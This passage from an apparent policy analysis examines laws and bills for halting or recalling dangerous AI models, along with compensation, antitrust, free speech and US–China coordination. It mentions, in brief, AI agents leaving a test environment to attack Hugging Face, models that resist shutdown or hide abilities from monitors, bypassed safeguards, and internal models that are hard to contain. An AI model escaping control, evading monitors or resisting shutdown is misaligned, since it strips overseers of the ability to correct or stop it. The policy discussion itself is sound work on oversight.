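Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all users or selected accounts, and shut the model down. CISA would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or reverting it to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

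An event outside structured testing counts as a covered incident if a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it.

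After receiving an order, the company would preserve the weights and usage data, notify users where practical, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check, for example by audit or inspection. If the company petitioned against the order, the Secretary would have five days to decide, and the petition would count as denied if the Secretary did not respond in that time. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

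The fine may be too small to deter the largest developers. A company earning $100 million a day from a model would lose less by paying $20 million a day than by obeying, although the government could also ask a court to compel it.

A more serious weakness is that the government can use this power only after an incident. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a test, which alone would not have justified an order. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the model would be pursuing its operator's goal, so the government might have to wait until the attack had killed 10 people or done $100 million of damage. Even then, the order would apply only to the company involved, while rivals offered models with the same skill.

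The bill would also exclude many companies. It covers only those that operate a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, make it available to others, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, Fable 5 would not have qualified in June 2026, because it had earned nothing in 2025.

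The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue for the bill. But most of that attack came from a research model that OpenAI had not offered to customers, which a strict reading of the bill would exclude. OpenAI could also argue that the attack took place during structured testing, though the agents had left the test environment. CISA could widen the definitions of covered companies and models each year, but could not remove the exemption for organisations that use or share a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

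### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow the government to act before anyone is hurt. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The power covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, however little they earn.

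An order could stop a model's development, release or internal use, so it could have applied to OpenAI's research model if that model was large enough. An order could also cover only certain users or purposes. For example, the Secretary could stop public access but let approved hospitals keep using the model.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, before completing a technical assessment. The developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. If the developer requested a hearing on day 10, the Secretary would have until day 40 to decide, and the provisional order would expire on day 45 unless a final order had replaced it. A developer that requested a hearing on day 1 could expect a decision by about day 31.

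During this time, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. A 19-day halt, the length of Fable 5's, could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. Courts could review a final order but overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Each renewal would need a new finding, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

The bill covers derivatives much better than a list of hashes could. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover any version made by retraining, compressing or merging the original. It would also cover new models trained after the order largely on the original's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer and those working with it. An insurer that had downloaded the weights a year earlier would probably not have to stop using them, even though its model was on the list.

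The Secretary would have to issue five orders to halt models from five developers. Each developer might object that its model added nothing to what the others offered. The bill partly addresses this objection by excluding only information that is publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

The bill would also prevent federal officials, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat the June letter, although the Commerce Department could claim a different reason, such as keeping the model from foreign military intelligence.

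### Anthropic's draft, and the bills after the elections

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

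A court can rule quickly. In the DigiCert case, a Utah judge ruled within a day of the company's warning to customers. Proving that a catastrophe was imminent could take much longer, especially if the evidence came from a few tests that the developer disputed.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the three proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

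*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI, the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. It leaves out the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, but Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the original, has not formally joined the new version.

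The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. The emergency power would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). President Trump could veto any of these bills, and he opposed AI regulation as recently as September (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

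### Powers in the EU, Britain and China

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission normally gives the provider at least 10 working days to respond before acting, but can skip this step in an emergency.

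The power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 sought to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but not this power. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

A request under Article 93 goes to one provider. If the Commission asked Alibaba to recall a Qwen model, businesses that had downloaded it would have no duty under that article to stop using it. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, so few makers of derivatives would count as providers. Separately, national authorities can order anyone who supplies or uses a dangerous AI system, meaning a product built on a model,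 to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. They could therefore act against an insurer's chatbot, but they would have to deal with each product separately.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate large data centres and let ministers give them binding instructions to protect national security. Supporters of an amendment wanted an explicit power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Such a power could stop a model without its developer's help, but it would not cover a model running on an office server.

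British ministers already have a broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In an emergency that threatens serious harm, they can make regulations that ban specified activities or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could use them to ban anyone in the country from running a class of models, though the maximum prison sentence for disobeying would be three months.

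China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public but not models that companies use only internally. Providers must stop illegal content when they find it and retrain the model to prevent it. Regulators can suspend the service of a provider that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. In a major security emergency, the State Council, China's cabinet, can also approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area.

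### California's "full shutdown" and state reporting laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before starting training, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and its derivatives. Large computing companies would also have needed the ability to shut down customers' work.

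Supporters of open models objected that no developer could shut down copies on other people's computers, so the duty would in effect ban the release of weights. Legislators responded by limiting the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control, which left out downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it would regulate the most expensive models while smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

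California then passed SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents rather than maintain the ability to shut models down. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier model safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

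The California and New York laws could supply the evidence for a halt, but neither gives an official the power to order one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on incident reporting. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

### Who pays for a halt

The AI Kill Switch Act and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act do not provide for compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but courts let it impose many losses without payment when it is preventing harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down cedar trees that spread a disease to apple orchards, and the Supreme Court did not require the state to pay for the trees. In 2002 the court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation. A developer whose model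 was off for 30 days would probably have a weak claim.

Paying some operators could still make sense. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry that it orders destroyed because of bird flu, but not for birds that have already died of it, so farmers have a reason to report an outbreak early. A similar fund could pay small operators to move to another model if they stopped within a day. In the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, such operators and other unreachable users accounted for 3% of use and never stopped. If payment persuaded all of them to stop after a day, it would prevent 0.03 × (720 − 24), or about 21 share-hours of use over 30 days. The actual reduction would be smaller because criminals presumably would not apply.

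Paying the developer is harder to justify, because full compensation would reduce its incentive to test a model carefully before release. A fair compromise might be to pay developers only when the government had no reasonable basis for the order.

### Liability for obeying or ignoring a notice

A cloud company that cuts off customers merely because it was asked to may face claims for breach of contract, like the one Alegeus brought against DigiCert. A legal order gives it a much better defence. Legislators could extend similar protection, perhaps for the first 72 hours, to anyone who stops in good faith after receiving an authenticated notice. That would give the government time to issue an order or let the notice lapse.

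An operator that ignores a voluntary notice also takes a risk, because if the model later harmed someone, the victim could use the notice to show that the operator had known of the danger. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others.

The sender of a notice also needs some protection from lawsuits. A research institute that wrongly called a model dangerous could cost the developer millions of dollars, and fear of being sued might keep the institute quiet even when it was right. The law could protect senders who make honest mistakes, but not a competitor that sends a notice it knows to be false.

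### Free speech

American courts have treated computer code as speech since the 1990s, but they have also let the government restrict what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against websites that published a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than any idea it expressed.

An order to stop running a dangerous model would probably survive a court challenge on similar reasoning. An order against publishing its weights would be harder to defend, because courts are especially suspicious of bans imposed before publication. No court has settled whether weights count as speech. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions, but Legion dropped the case before a judge ruled.

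### Misuse of the power

An official could use a halt to punish a company for political reasons. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the June letter arrived. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and forbidden defence contractors to do business with it. A federal court in California called the government's record justifying these actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

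An appeals court considering a related challenge refused to immediately suspend the designation, giving more weight to the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). A divided panel later ruled for the Pentagon, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Judges may similarly defer to a government that says a model threatens national security.

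Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the June order. Officials said that no other model had reached the same level, so this does not prove that they acted out of spite. But outsiders could not check the officials' claim, because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence.

A power to halt a whole class of models would be harder to aim at one company, because the same test would apply to its rivals. It would also do more damage if someone misused it. An official could still define the class to include only one disfavoured model, so independent testers should apply the definition to every model that might fit.

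### What a class-wide recall law would need

Aviation law lets a regulator stop a whole class of machines. When the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, everyone who operates that type of aircraft in the United States must obey it, whether or not they contributed to the fault. A law for AI models could apply just as broadly and include parts of the other laws and bills.

| Part of the law | What it should provide | Closest existing model |
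|---|---|---|
| Models covered | A class defined by origin, capability or flaw, including derivatives | FRONTIER Act's rule on modified models |
| People bound | Everyone who runs or distributes the model, including for internal use | Airworthiness directives |
| Trigger | Strong evidence of danger, before anyone is hurt | FRONTIER Act's emergency orders |
| Review | A judge examines the evidence within days, while the halt continues | None of the bills above |
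| Compliance | Records of models in use, confirmation and random inspections | AI Kill Switch Act's audits |
| Costs | Protection for those who obey, and help for small operators | Bird flu payments |
| Limits on misuse | Published reasons, independent tests and an expiry date | FRONTIER Act, in part |

The review deadline matters because a halt can do most of its good and much of its harm in the first few weeks. Seven days would probably be enough for two laboratories to repeat a test and a judge to hear both sides. If the judge found the evidence too weak, the halt would end long before the 45 days the FRONTIER Act allows.

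The law should require less of small operators than of large ones. A cloud company with a million customers can maintain a tested off switch and keep staff on call at night. An insurer with one server may need only to keep a record of its models and shut down any covered by an order once it learns of the order. US agencies can give legal notice to everyone by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but few insurers read it. Prison and the largest fines should therefore apply only to people who knew about an order and ignored it.

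Recall laws also depend on someone collecting evidence about dangerous models. After the attack on Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold of the research group LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about the models that companies use internally. Without these, even a government with a good recall law might first learn of a dangerous model from news reports.

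## Agreement among competitors and governments

No American law yet lets the government order everyone to stop running a dangerous class of models, so a halt may depend on rival developers agreeing to one. Each developer may believe that stopping is right but keep running its models because it expects to lose customers to the others if it stops alone.

### Why a developer might not stop

Suppose developers A and B have equally dangerous models and must decide at the same time whether to withdraw them. The table gives invented payoffs, which combine profit with the value each company places on avoiding harm.

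| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A continues | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If A thinks B will stop with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from stopping and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from continuing. Stopping is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or p ≥ 1/2. Both companies do best if both stop, and the only obstacle is each company's doubt that the other will.

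If the payoff for continuing alone rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because the other company's customers sign long contracts, continuing brings 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which is more than 3p for any p. Both companies then continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading developers. Whether the term fits depends on how much a company gains by continuing alone, which nobody has measured.

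Developers sometimes pause or slow work on their own. Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In August 2026, the company said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A developer whose own model has just attacked another company has less to gain from continuing, whatever its rivals do.

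Agreement gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose the payoffs stay at the original values, a halt works only if everyone stops, and the developers decide independently.

| Developers | How likely each rival must be to stop before stopping pays | Chance that all rivals stop if each is 90% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 66% |
| 12 | 94% | 31% |

The table is too pessimistic in one respect, since a halt by eleven of twelve developers could still prevent a lot of harm. Companies also watch one another, so if one stops, others may follow.

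### Verification, penalties and conditional pledges

A company that can check on its rival doesn't have to guess p. Checks help even when the payoff for continuing alone is 4, because a halt lasts for weeks and A can restart its model once it catches B cheating. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over 30 days and A catches B after d days. B then gains at the 30-day rate of 4 for the first d days and 1 for the rest, for a total of 1 + d/10. This exceeds the 3 it would get by stopping only if d is more than 20. Test queries could expose a public service much sooner, while secret training would probably take longer to find, even with monitoring of chips. Checks deter cheating much less near a fixed end date, because B then loses little if A restarts.

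A penalty also works after the halt ends. If any developer that continues loses more than 1, stopping becomes the better choice in both versions of the example, whatever the other does. The contracts in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme would include penalties, but only for companies that sign.

A conditional pledge removes the risk of stopping alone, provided that the pledges are binding. A promises to stop if B makes the same promise. If B signs, both stop and each get a payoff of 3. If B refuses, A's pledge never takes effect and each get 1, the same as if A had not signed.

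With five developers, the pledge needs a rule for how many must sign before it takes effect. If all five must sign, any one company can block the halt. If four are enough, a single refusal can't block it, but each company would prefer to be the one left out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with both problems. It took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, and its members restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out.

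### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Many of the developers' own employees said in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that competition was keeping their companies from slowing down. The statement came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. A copy of the signature list saved that day had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

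The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing. He also quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The list therefore shows the views of many senior people but not of most employees.

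The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They mainly feared that AI systems would soon do most of the work of designing their successors, faster than people could understand or control. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They also set no danger threshold and did not mention recalling released models.

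Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Meta was divided. Its chief scientist signed the statement on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Critics objected to the statement for several reasons. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". They could, but in the example above a company that stops alone gets nothing. Others suspected the leading companies of trying to shut out smaller competitors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought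 the wording understated the danger.

The government's response was mixed. Altman said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, and Representative Ted Lieu linked the statement to his AI Kill Switch Act. In September President Trump rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". He then announced an AI task force but gave few details, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

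The Washington think tank IFP tried to turn the request into policy. It found the danger uncertain but serious enough to prepare for, and suggested setting thresholds in advance for risky automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. This could make stopping more attractive, because a company that paused its research could still earn money from its chips.

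### From statements to a framework

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate it together and let third parties verify it. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see the framework as a substitute for laws. They left the companies to work out what would trigger a slowdown and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

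Nine days later, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow down now, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This is some evidence that one company's move can change what the others do, though a company gives up far less by posting on social media than by withdrawing a product.

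Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could tell each company that the other's model was off without revealing how that model worked. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader may well lose less from a slowdown than a company trying to catch up.

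In November Amodei followed the essay with proposals for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier.

Outside evaluators would be especially useful for unreleased models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones, and internal tests had found them hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping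 a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

Rivals can't see an unreleased model, so they can't tell whether its developer has stopped work on it or is preparing to overtake them.

### When an agreement to stop may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer can withdraw its own model for its own reasons, but if several agree to withdraw theirs, a court might treat the agreement like one between oil companies to pump less oil. Courts condemn the most clearly anticompetitive agreements without considering the reasons for them. In other cases they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public safety arguments do badly even then. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an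 engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four developers on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They argued that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. Their evidence included the chief executives' public replies to Amodei. Similar statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to bring such a case. A signed contract to pause would be much stronger evidence. Winning plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so company lawyers have good reason to be careful.

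Sharing information is legally safer if each company then makes its own decision. A developer could probably tell its rivals, "Our model can break into hospital networks, and we are withdrawing it at 14:00." If it added, "We will do this only if you withdraw yours," it would be proposing an agreement. That makes a conditional pledge one of the riskiest options legally, even though it removes the risk of stopping alone.

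Fear of the law affects even exchanges that are probably legal. In distillation, one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In 2026 the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidelines should cover.

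Developers could get legal protection in several ways.

| Protection | How soon it would help | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the agencies | At once, if published before the emergency | Customers and states could still sue |
| A review letter on one plan | Often after months | The danger may not wait |
| An exemption passed by Congress | As soon as companies give notice | Companies may have to prove their purpose in court |
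| A government order to stop | As soon as it arrives | An official must have the power and be willing to use it |

Antitrust agencies can answer faster when they choose to. In March 2020 they promised to review proposals for cooperation on Covid-19 within seven days, which would still be slow for an attack already under way. If the government orders companies to stop, they don't need an agreement with each other. Companies can generally lobby together for such an order without breaking antitrust law.

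The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), a bill from July 2026, would create an exemption allowing companies to agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce certain security risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons and the loss of people's ability to monitor or shut down an AI system. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but would not need to wait for approval. The department would keep the notice secret, which would suit a halt under embargo.

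If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. IFP supports the bill but wants courts to dismiss protected cases promptly, because companies might otherwise face a long and expensive search through their documents before they could use the defence. An American exemption would not protect companies from competition law in Europe or elsewhere.

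Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin. The objection is much stronger against a broad exemption for slowing AI, which could protect the leaders' profits for years, than against a 14-day halt of named models with published evidence and an outside party deciding when it ends.

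### The US-China channel and the AI institutes

An agreement among American companies would leave out the Chinese developers Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write matching guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification technologies each would accept.

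Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither side announced a rule for when one country should halt a model because of a warning from the other.

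A communication channel is useful only if the other side answers. On 4 February 2023, the day the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Government AI institutes could supply the technical evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but it cannot order anyone to stop a model. Its members have run joint tests to make their methods and results easier to compare. China is not a member, though IFP suggests that the network cooperate with Chinese institutes. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights were released, so they can work together quickly.

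### What would make a foreign warning believable

A government that receives a warning has to consider whether the sender merely wants to hurt a competitor. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. They expect Washington to send a warning in 80% of cases where such a danger is real and in 20% of cases where it is not. After a warning, they should put the chance of danger at

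(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

The warning is more credible if Washington also halts American models of the same class, because a false warning would then be expensive. If the officials expect Washington to do this in 60% of real cases and 2% of false ones, the halt raises their estimate of the chance of danger to about 61%.

The sender should also make the claim easy to check. For an open-weight model, the sender can name the exact version and describe a test that the other country's institute can repeat within a day. For a hosted model, the developer would have to give foreign testers access. The sender could include the other details in a signed halt notice sent through the incident channel.

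To avoid teaching the other government how to use the dangerous skill, the sender could begin with a test that shows the skill on a harmless target and hold back the working attack.

### Whether rivals abroad would carry on

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, puts the American lead over China in AI at only six to nine months and says that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If American developers stopped all training for 30 days and Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by about a month, and an eight-month halt could erase it. Chinese developers might also win customers who would be slow to return.

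A developer loses less of its lead by recalling a model than by halting training, because it can keep working on safer successors. Withdrawing a hosted model may even slow competitors that train on its outputs. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable in developing Kimi K3. If that is right, switching Fable off also deprived Moonshot of a source of training data.

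The opposing argument begins with dangers that cross borders. IFP expects today's most dangerous capabilities to spread as training becomes more efficient, so Chinese companies may soon face the same risks as American ones. In Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in promising not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Nobody enforces the promise, and a company can choose a threshold that its own models will not reach.

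The shared interest is strongest for models that could help terrorists create a pandemic or that could spread beyond anyone's control. A country that was alone in keeping such a model running would gain little, because its own people would be in danger too. In the two-developer example, that makes the payoff for continuing alone closer to 2 than to 4, and a reliable warning and some verification might be enough for an agreement. Agreement is harder for a model that excels at breaking into foreign networks, since each government may want to keep one for its own spies.
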